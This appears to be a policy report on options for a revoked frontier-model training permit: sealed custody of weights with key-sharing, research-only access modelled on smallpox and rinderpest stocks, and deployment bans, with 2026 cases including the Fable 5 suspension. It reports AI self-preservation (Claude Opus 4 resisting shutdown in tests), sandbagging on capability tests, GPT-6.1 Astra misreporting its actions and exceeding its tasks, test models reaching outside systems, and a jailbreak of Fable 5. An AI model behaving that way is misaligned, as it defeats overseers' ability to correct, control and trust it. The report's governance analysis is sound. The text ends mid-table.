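US drug law has the closest legal rule to sealed custody. Manufacturers, pharmacies and doctors need a federal registration to handle controlled substances. Under the U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2021), the Attorney General may place their stock under seal when he suspends or revokes that registration. Nobody may dispose of the stock until the time for an appeal has passed or all appeals have ended, except that a court may order the sale of perishable drugs and hold the money. Once a revocation is final,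 the stock belongs to the government, which must dispose of it. The sealing rule is the same in a 2026 copy of the Code.

Subsection (g) has a more lenient rule for a registration that has expired or whose holder has stopped doing business. Officials may still seize or seal the stock, but they hold it for the owner's benefit. They must tell the owner how to get it back, and they can't dispose of it for at least 180 days. A moratorium that treated lapse differently from revocation would therefore have a precedent in existing law.

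The section also lets the Attorney General limit a revocation to one substance. The same kind of power would let a moratorium authority seal checkpoints 27 to 40 and leave the first 26 alone. The Attorney General must normally give the registrant at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, but may suspend a registration at once if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety. A developer could copy its weights many times in 30 days, so the authority would need a similar emergency power, covering breaches as well as dangers.

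Under the federal rule, a final revocation always ends in forfeiture. The D.C. Code has a nearly identical rule, except that officials "may" take the stock but don't have to. The optional version suits custody better, because a seal is meant to leave the choice open.

Drug law, however, has no third party, because the government that revokes the registration also seals the stock and then becomes its owner. Copyright law gives that role to a court. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a judge may impound copies that a plaintiff claims are infringing while the case is pending, along with the equipment for making them and records of their manufacture and sale. The final judgment may order their destruction or some other reasonable disposition. A court can therefore seal material before anyone has proved a breach, and the order can cover equipment and records, which are the counterparts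 of training code and logs.

These laws support a seal that lasts as long as a dispute. The nearest precedent for custody that might last decades is nuclear. To prevent stockpiling, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, may require countries to deposit surplus plutonium and similar material with it. Article XII.A.5 of its Statute applies this to material produced by projects the IAEA oversees, beyond what the country needs for research or reactors. The IAEA must return the material promptly when the country asks for it for a permitted use.

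The IAEA has hardly used this power, if at all. Between 1978 and 1982, governments discussed an international plutonium store based on it but failed to agree. One dispute was over when a country could have its plutonium back. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower had proposed an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield sees some similarity between that bank and his plan for a jointly trained AI model, but participants would use the model rather than lock it away.

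A country that already owns something valuable is unlikely to hand it to an international body on vague terms. Under a moratorium, the authority can set the terms of custody earlier, when the developer wants permission to train and doesn't have the model yet. The training permit can require the developer to consent to custody and to the exact conditions for release.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

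In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step that avoids irreversibly ruling out any options.

Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retiring models. Some users are attached to a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Most speculatively, a model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions to avoid being shut down when the testers left it no other options.

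Anthropic has since broadened the commitment slightly, with one exception. In Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, the company says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. It reserves the right to delete them in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists its retired models, still refers to the preservation commitment.

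Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, saying it goes further than anything he had seen at other AI companies. But the promise would not protect the example model, which is unfinished and unreleased, and its exception for legal duties would cover a destruction order. It also isn't third-party custody, since Anthropic keeps both the files and the keys. It mainly supports the claim that keeping weights for a long time is affordable.

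The safety reason for custody might matter more. If a capable model had learned that revocation meant erasure, it might have a reason to mislead inspectors, and requiring custody instead could weaken that reason. The evidence for this is thin and comes from fictional scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means of arguing for its survival. It also isn't clear that a model would react better to an indefinite seal than to deletion.

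### Theft, defection and seals that never end

One objection to custody is that somebody could steal the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced states. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), want to confine weights to a few physical sites. They warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years.

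These warnings mainly concern models that people are training or using. A company that serves a model to customers has to keep the weights on many connected machines, whereas a sealed model is kept offline. To steal it, a thief would need the drives from one place and a key share from each of three others. The weights are most exposed during sealing and each later opening, when they are unencrypted on a working computer. Custody is therefore fairly safe if the holders open the files once in five years for a tribunal, but much less safe if they open them every month. If the custodian holds many models, each needs its own key so that one theft doesn't expose them all.

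A government might also try to take its weights back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could use escrow to back up its commitments about powerful AI. The United States would hand money, other assets or perhaps computing resources to a third party, and would get them back only if it kept its word. An aggressive United States with powerful AI might steal the assets, but the paper suggests that whoever controls the escrow might be able to destroy them as soon as it notices the theft.

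That defence works for weights if soldiers seize the building, because three holders in other countries can destroy their shares and leave the soldiers with unusable data. It doesn't work against covert copying. Unlike a theft of money, copying decrypted weights leaves the original in place, so the custodian may never notice, and destroying its own copy would not affect the thief's. *Demonstrating Restraint* also expresses doubt that any politically feasible deposit would change what the United States does, given how much powerful AI would be worth. This is less of a problem for sealed weights, which are meant to keep one model out of use rather than to serve as a bond.

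The custodian might break the agreement or come under a government's control. If it holds only the drives and not the keys, it can lose or destroy the model but can't run it. A government that wanted to use the model would still need three of the key holders to cooperate, so the key holders shouldn't all depend on the same government.

The objection that seals tend to become permanent is harder to answer. An official can be blamed for releasing a model if something goes wrong, or for destroying it if somebody needs it later, so the safest choice for the official is to do nothing. Drug law doesn't solve this, because the subsection sets a minimum of 180 days for stock from an expired registration but no maximum. A seal that nobody ever reviews is arguably worse than releasing or destroying the model, because the developer has lost the model just as if it had been erased, and everyone else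 still faces the risk of theft.

A deadline helps only if something happens when officials miss it. If the default is another year under seal, the seal is permanent in practice, but if the default is destruction, a disagreement among the holders could erase a model that most of them wanted to keep. A reasonable compromise would let the holders renew the seal a fixed number of times, with a published reason each time, and then require them to destroy their shares.

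### Choosing the custodian

The Technical Body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the obvious candidate for custodian because it would already have inspectors, experts and a duty of confidentiality, but it would probably also play a large part in revoking the exemption. It would then be keeping the evidence in a dispute about its own decision. Nor would it be independent of the great powers. The Executive Council, which begins as the United States and China, appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall him, and the council's members pay the regular budget.

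A neutral state would have no stake in the appeal, but it might want to use the model itself, and a small country could struggle to resist a large one that wanted the drives. Choosing a country without big data centres doesn't remove the temptation to run the model, since 16 chips have enough memory to hold the example model.

A court is used to keeping evidence for both sides, and its decision to unseal the weights would have more authority than a regulator's. But China would hardly trust an American court with an American developer's weights, and the United States would hardly trust a Chinese court with a Chinese developer's. An international tribunal would avoid that problem, but it would probably have to hire someone else to store the weights. Courts therefore seem better suited to deciding when to unseal the weights than to storing them.

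Joint custody by the United States and China most directly addresses the fear that one of them will secretly use the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. A vault for encrypted drives should be easier to build, because it doesn't have to compute anything, and guards from both countries could watch it together. But under a purely joint arrangement, either country can refuse to open the files, so a diplomatic crisis could freeze an unrelated appeal.

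The authority can use more than one of these, because different parties can hold the drives and the key. The United States and China could guard the vault together, while a tribunal settles disputes over the conditions for release. The five key shares could go to the two countries, the Technical Body, a neutral state and the tribunal, so that neither country could open the files alone.

With a three-of-five split, however, the United States and China could still open the files together by pressuring the Technical Body, whose head they appoint. Other countries might object to that. A four-of-five split would also require the neutral state or the tribunal to agree, but it would let the two powers make the files unreadable without anyone else's consent. The risk of losing the files is probably the better one to take for a model that can design pathogens, but probably not for a medical model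 whose developer has a good case on appeal.

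## The case for research-only access

Researchers can't learn anything from a sealed model. Suppose inspectors stopped the example run because the model gave wrong answers in tests of dangerous abilities, although it answered similar questions correctly at other times. The model seems to hide what it can do, though nobody trained it to. With research-only access, the authority could let researchers study the model to find out what went wrong.

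The argument for research-only access is that a moratorium should give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of today's models as effectively opaque, because nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. A model that has misbehaved gives researchers a real case to explain. They could look for the cause and develop a test that detects the same behaviour in other models. If the authority erases the model, they may wait a long time for another, since the moratorium exists to stop people from training models like it.

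The checkpoints would let researchers find when the behaviour began. If it persisted once it appeared, they could find the first checkpoint that shows it in at most six rounds, each time testing the middle one of those remaining and ruling out about half. Suppose it is checkpoint 23. The training between checkpoints 22 and 23 then probably triggered the behaviour, and the logs show which data the developer used in that period. A custodian that kept only two checkpoints would have lost this evidence. All 40 take up 40 terabytes without their resume data.

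The case for research-only access is much weaker if a model that anyone can download shows the same behavior, because researchers can study that one instead. It is also weaker when the problem is dangerous knowledge. If a model can design pathogens, the explanation may simply be that it was trained on a lot of biology, and that finding is worth little compared with the risk of keeping the model in use.

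### Questioning the model, reading its internal activity and training it further

Questioning the model means giving it inputs and recording its answers. Researchers could reword a test many times to find what triggers wrong answers, such as a mention of safety or an exam-like format. This leaves the weights unchanged and mostly doesn't advance capability. But Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better, so researchers might discover how to get better performance from the model than its developer did. Anyone who took away enough of its answers could also use them to train another model through distillation.

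Researchers can look deeper by recording the model's activations, the billions of intermediate numbers it produces while computing an answer. They can then compare the activations behind ordinary mistakes with those behind the suspicious ones. A pattern that appears only in the suspicious cases could become a detector for other models. Recording activations doesn't change the weights either, but it can advance capability indirectly, because someone who understands how a model solves a problem may see how to build a better or cheaper model. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research of that kind, so somebody would have to check the findings before publication.

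Further training carries the most risk. Researchers might train the model to try its best on every test, to see what it had been hiding. The resulting copy would use its dangerous abilities on request, making it worse than the model the authority stopped. Researchers might instead try to train the behaviour away and then check whether it had really gone.

The most informative experiment would repeat the training between checkpoints 22 and 23 with part of the data removed. If the behaviour no longer appeared, the removed data would be a likely cause. Each repeat costs about $104,000 and produces a model roughly as capable as checkpoint 23, so it gives the developer no new capability. The research rules should forbid general training past checkpoint 40, because that would add capability. Under the MIRI draft, even the repeat would probably need its own exemption, because the resulting model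 would have had more than 10^24 FLOP of training.

So the authority could approve questioning and reading fairly readily, but should decide on each training experiment separately.

### How the access would work

The developer has to stop using the weights before anyone else can start. US law already requires this for select agents, which are germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, such as the Ebola virus. Laboratories must be registered to hold them. If the government revokes or suspends a registration, section 73.8 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to stop all use immediately, secure the material against theft, loss and release, and follow the health secretary's instructions for disposing of it. *Administrative review*, the section on appeals, gives the laboratory 30 calendar days to appeal in writing, but a revocation stays in force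 in the meantime.

The rule has no exception for a laboratory in the middle of a valuable experiment, but it doesn't always require destruction, since the secretary decides where the material goes. A moratorium could likewise require the developer to stop all work on the example model on the day of revocation, and require new approval for any later research.

Researchers from any member state could then apply. An application would state the research question, the checkpoints, the kind of access and the project's end date, and explain why no openly available model would do. A panel whose members have no projects of their own would assess the application, and the authority would decide. WHO divides the work similarly for smallpox research, where an expert committee assesses each project and the WHO Secretariat approves it.

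The model would run in a guarded facility, which could be small because the weights fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips. The small size would also help prevent anyone from finishing the original training run, which would take another 2×10^24 FLOP, or almost ten years on 16 chips at the example's speed. The chips' memory also couldn't hold the weights and resume data of one checkpoint, which total 9 terabytes. If the authority approved repeating the training between two checkpoints, the operator could bring in a thousand chips for 52 hours and then remove them.

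The facility also has to control what data leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the data connection around a group of chips so that it can carry text but is too slow for the chips to join a larger training run. A similar limit would protect the weights, since sending out one terabyte at 10 megabytes a day would take 274 years. But about 1.6 million words of the model's answers could still leave each day, so the limit wouldn't prevent distillation. A reviewer would therefore have to read everything before it left, release the findings and any detectors, and keep nearly all the raw answers and activations inside.

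Scher and Thiergart also discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. A Chinese researcher could use one to test an American model without seeing its weights. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, so the guards would still be needed.

### Testing under Article XIII

Article XIII of the MIRI draft contains a narrow version of research access. The Technical Body may require tests of any model produced by a declared training run within the limits of Article IV. Its officials conduct the tests at its facilities or at monitored chip clusters. Member states may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. They cannot access a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. The Director-General can release detailed results, even to the public, if that may be necessary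 to reduce the chance of human extinction.

These tests are meant to show whether the treaty's limits need changing. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that officials could also look at training data and test for unexpected behaviour, which is closer to research. The article may not cover a run that lost its permission over a breach, because such a run might not count as "within the limits".

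A moratorium could extend Article XIII by letting outside researchers design tests for the officials to run, without giving the researchers access to the weights. This would work well for questioning the model, since a researcher can write a thousand prompts in advance, but badly for reading its internal activity, since researchers usually need to see one measurement before choosing the next. For that work, they would have to be inside the facility.

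Article X, however, requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. Read literally, this includes the full test results, so everyone else would get the summaries.

### Smallpox virus since 1980

The longest-running research-only arrangement for something dangerous covers the smallpox virus. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories are still authorised to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993 but gave in to pressure from the United States and other developed countries that wanted to keep them for research.

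The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, has returned to the question repeatedly since then. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) gives the terms of the 1999 decision. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) and *根除天花* (2024, in Chinese) cover most of the other decisions.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set a date for destruction, subject to confirmation |
| 1999 | Allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and asked for experts to establish what research had to come first |
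| 2002 | Extended this, provided that research was time-limited and aimed at definite results |
| 2007 | Confirmed the extension and asked for a major review in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but left the date until research allowed and members agreed |
| 2016 | Asked for a new review of research needs and put the matter off until 2019 |
| 2019 | Considered arguments for up to five more years of research |
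| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus |

The next review is due by 2029, according to the WHO web page *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* (variola is the smallpox virus). By 2029, the stocks will have been kept for 36 years past their first destruction date.

Researchers need WHO's permission for any work with live smallpox virus and must do it in one of the two maximum-containment laboratories. WHO teams inspect both laboratories every two years and have repeatedly found the stocks secure. The research has been useful. In July 2018, the US drug regulator approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. Several countries later used smallpox drugs and vaccines against mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide from 2022.

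But research on live smallpox virus has never quite finished. After the antiviral tecovirimat was developed, WHO's advisory committee on the research wanted a second drug that works differently. In 2018 most members saw no need for live virus to develop vaccines beyond those already under study. WHO reports that in October 2023 the committee called further vaccines, such as mRNA ones, essential for controlling any new outbreak. It also concluded that live virus was still essential for carrying out its recommendations. The committee considered 10 projects in 2018 and 12 in 2023.

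Sequencing is another example. After a major review in 2011, the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, made jointly with two other campaign groups, argued that the number of projects should be falling towards zero and that the need for sequencing had already been met. But WHO's research programme for 2020 to 2023 listed 40 virus samples for the CDC to sequence and 50 for VECTOR, and in 2023 the committee was still recommending that the laboratories finish sequencing them.

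Each reason for continuing was plausible, and mpox strengthened some of them. This makes the precedent more worrying for a moratorium, because honest scientists with good reasons can postpone an end date as effectively as dishonest ones.

WHO has been able to see smaller stocks of smallpox virus studied and then destroyed. In June 2014, 16 old vials of possible smallpox virus were found in a US facility outside the authorised laboratory. Six contained live virus, including one previously unknown strain. The authorised laboratory sequenced these samples and then destroyed all the material in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

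### Rinderpest since 2011

Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared the world free of it in 2011. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2011 survey found material containing the virus in 44 laboratories in 35 countries. WOAH's members resolved that laboratories without approved high-containment facilities must destroy the material or send it to a laboratory with such facilities. By 2021, only 14 institutes in 12 countries still held any.

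In 2015, FAO and WOAH began a project called Sequence and Destroy. A laboratory sequences the full genome of each virus, deposits the sequence in a public database and then destroys the sample. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* describes the sequencing as an incentive, because scientists are more willing to give up dangerous samples if they can keep the data.

The Pirbright Institute in England held most of the world's laboratory samples of rinderpest virus, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020) explains that the institute's scientists sequenced all their distinct samples, including 51 wild viruses, so that they could recover them if needed. The scientists disinfected, heat-sterilised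 and burned 286 vials in February 2018, and destroyed the last of the archive on 14 June 2019. The institute puts the total at more than 3,000 samples.

The rules have tightened since. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution from May, renews the approval of eight facilities for three years, provided FAO does the same. Each facility needs permission from both organisations before using the material for research, and must work towards "an ever-reducing inventory". The draft classes only vaccines, the vaccine strains in WOAH's manual and materials for making vaccines as essential, and says everything else, including viruses collected from infected animals, should be destroyed. WOAH (2026) lists the resolution among the session's final resolutions.

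The rinderpest programme has problems too. When Budke and colleagues interviewed the directors of institutes that held the virus, several didn't know exactly what was in their stocks. Two of the six unapproved institutes had no plans to destroy or transfer theirs. WOAH has also kept renewing its approvals, in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026. But the stocks have shrunk between renewals, while no date has been set for destroying the official smallpox collections.

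Part of the difference comes from the rules. Smallpox virus is kept until the Assembly agrees that the research is done, whereas rinderpest virus is supposed to be destroyed unless it is on a short list of essential material. Governments also have more reason to keep looking for smallpox drugs, because smallpox kills people and rinderpest kills cattle. In addition, the United States and Russia hold the smallpox stocks and have a say in when to destroy them.

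An authority can't copy Sequence and Destroy exactly, because scientists can destroy a virus and keep the genetic sequence needed to rebuild it, whereas a complete record of a model's weights is the model itself. Researchers who studied the example model and then erased it would keep only their test results, some activations and perhaps a detector. They would lose more than Pirbright did but leave less danger behind. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* notes the irony that progress in rebuilding viruses made destruction easier to accept but may also have made rinderpest more likely to return.

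### Keeping the research limited

Researchers might start with a project on why the example model gives wrong answers in tests. In a second project they might study whether it also does so in other languages, and in a third whether further training removes the problem. Within a few years, they could be training improved versions of a model that the moratorium was supposed to stop.

The smallpox programme came close to such an expansion. In 2004, the WHO (2004) committee on smallpox research referred questions about genetically engineering the virus to two other WHO bodies for a final decision. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee had recommended letting the two laboratories insert a marker gene into the virus and letting other laboratories hold fragments of up to 20% of its genome. WHO's rules now prohibit genetic engineering of the virus but let other laboratories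 hold up to 20% of its genome.

A moratorium could list the permitted research questions when it first grants access, and leave decisions on new ones to a body that neither runs the facility nor does the research. Anyone proposing a new question would have to publish a justification, including what earlier projects found and why the new one needs this particular model. Outsiders could then check whether the programme is winding down, as campaigners did with smallpox. Publication didn't persuade the World Health Assembly to destroy the virus, however, so a deadline is needed too.

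Approved users might also gain an advantage. A researcher who spends a year studying a frontier model leaves with knowledge that no reviewer can remove, and may later work for a developer or a government. Mixed teams from rival countries would at least keep one side from learning alone. The authority could also require that releasable findings go to everyone on the same day, and bar researchers from working for a developer for a few years afterwards. The MIRI draft already allows monitoring of the employment of people who used to do restricted research. But mixed teams would not help countries that have no researchers on them. As long as Article X gives the United States and China everything, the other members have good reason to object to research that is too sensitive to publish.

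The hardest objection to research-only access is that the research may never be finished. Alignment research could take decades, and there will always be another experiment worth doing. A fixed end date would not guarantee an end, because the body that sets it may be free to extend it, as the World Health Assembly did with its 2002 limit for the smallpox programme.

An end date therefore limits access only if it is hard to change. The original training permit could limit access to three years and allow one two-year extension, which a majority of the members with no researchers in the programme would have to approve. Otherwise, access would end automatically. The authority could also require the set of stored checkpoints to shrink over time, as stocks of rinderpest virus have. Once researchers had traced the behaviour to checkpoint 23, they would need only checkpoints 22, 23 and 40, and the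 operator could erase the other 37. To get any extension, the researchers would have to specify what they were giving up.

The deadline could still end the research too early. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as in its early stages, and a method invented in year six might explain what five years of work had not. The authority could move the last checkpoint into sealed custody when access ends. That would preserve the chance to apply a later method, but research would remain a reason to keep the weights past the deadline. The risk is reasonable for a model with a strange fault and no dangerous skills, but not for one that can design pathogens, because the better method might never come and the weights would remain a target for theft the whole time.

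## The case for a deployment ban alone

To impose a deployment ban, the authority only has to send the developer an order. The weights stay on the developer's disks, and nobody outside the company may use the model. Research-only access, by contrast, needs a guarded facility, a review panel and an operator that rival countries trust.

The argument for this option is that a model can't write malware or help to design a pathogen unless somebody runs it, so stopping its use stops the harm. The developer controls the servers and can switch the model off within hours, then on again just as quickly if the authority was wrong. The ban also takes no property, so the developer in the example has less reason to fight it than an order to erase $4.2 million worth of computing. Governments already have powers of this kind.

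A deployment ban stops customers from using the model, but the company can still do a great deal with it itself.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's *Article 93* page (text as of 27 July 2026) also lists two milder requests. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties under the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to take measures to reduce that risk. A systemic risk is one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic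 risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 93 does not clearly cover possession of the weights. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of "making available on the market", which covers supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. In general product law, a withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and a recall retrieves it from people who already have it. A recalled car goes back to its manufacturer, so the developer of a recalled model would presumably keep the weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that lists the same measures without adding deletion.

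The Commission might be able to go beyond a release ban by using its power to request risk mitigation, because Article 93 doesn't limit what the mitigation measures can be. It could perhaps ask a provider to stop running a model internally, or even to erase it. The provider would probably reply that a law about the European market doesn't govern files that never leave its own servers. So for the example run, the Commission could use Article 93 to ban release in the EU, but it would have at best an untested argument for anything stricter.

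### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A real case arose in the United States in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

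On Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Axios story that Demir (2026) summarises. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

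The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

None of the published passages requires Anthropic to delete the weights, seal them or hand them over. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds, which both concern who may receive a technology. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The law firm adds that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights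 or source code, as controlled technology.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because they send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The actual order also covered those employees, so it restricted internal use slightly. American staff could keep running the model, but foreign staff needed a licence.

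### How the government lifted the order

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5, even though it was the same model with more safeguards.

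On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models and withdrawn the controls on both. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which includes his statement, said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had pulled the models 18 days earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was at first restored only for a set of US organisations.

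Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

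This is good evidence that a government can impose and lift a deployment ban quickly. It also shows an advantage of leaving the weights with the developer, because Anthropic could work on the safeguards while the ban was in force. Under sealed custody, the custodian would have had to unseal the weights first, and if the weights had been destroyed, there would have been no model to fix.

### What critics and defenders said

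Defenders of the order said Anthropic had left the government no choice. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed that officials had asked the company to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that it refused. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was, saying that several weaker models it tested, its own and other companies', could find the same vulnerabilities. The source in Demir's article claimed that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

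Many critics objected less to the power than to the way the government used it. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a presidential order earlier that month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that a functioning administration would simply have asked for more testing or safeguards before the release (quoted in Japan Today).

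The order was also legally doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and receiving an answer probably doesn't count as an export, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The department could reply that access allows distillation, but the essay argues that this reply is weak. US rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Although the ban took no property from Anthropic, a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls.

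Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* raises an objection that matters more for a moratorium, which is that other models were close behind. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. Chinese companies also released capable open models in the week of the ban. Blocking one model therefore bought some time but little safety. A moratorium would weaken this objection by stopping competitors from training models with the same ability, though it would not remove the models they already had.

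The case is only partly comparable to a revoked exemption. The export-control order applied to models that Anthropic had trained lawfully and was free to keep. No permission to train had ended, so officials had no reason to ask whether the company should still have the weights. Rozenshtein notes that both sides also wanted a quick settlement, so the case offers little evidence about whether a ban would hold for ten years. The order worked because the models were available only on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. The law firm Paul Weiss warns that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

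### What a developer can do with a model it may not sell

In September 2026, OpenAI in effect imposed a deployment ban on itself by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

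Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reported that the company had briefly paused training its most capable models and had recently resumed with their internet access cut off. It isn't clear whether OpenAI made GPT-6.2 by training the shelved model further or by starting from something else. Either way, neither cancelling a release nor banning external release would prevent a company from training the model further.

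If the authority banned only the release of the example model, the developer's engineers could still use it to write code, including the code for their next training run, and to look for cheaper ways to train. They could also use its answers as training data, which would take little hardware.

A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the example model needs 2×10^12 FLOP per token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and would be faster.) Sixteen chips at the training speed assumed earlier deliver 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second. Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one, so suppose they manage a quarter of that speed:

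1.6×10^15 FLOP per second ÷ 2×10^12 FLOP per token = 800 tokens per second

In a year, the 16 chips would generate about 25 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the developer could further train an open model with 60 billion parameters on all of that output using about 9×10^21 FLOP, just under the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Nobody can predict how much of the original's ability the smaller model would pick up, but the developer would have broken neither the ban on release nor the limit on training.

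A model can also do damage before anyone releases it. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system database. Bloomberg reports that test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' online platforms. So the claim that harm comes from use is true only if "use" includes the developer's own tests, and a ban on release still allows those.

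However, a developer needs some internal use of a model to repair it. Anthropic could hardly have checked its new classifier without running Fable 5. An authority that forbids all internal use also prevents repairs, unless it allows the developer access for that purpose.

### Three kinds of ban

A deployment ban can mean several different rules, and they need very different monitoring.

| What the rule forbids | What the developer may still do | What inspectors have to watch |
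|---|---|---|
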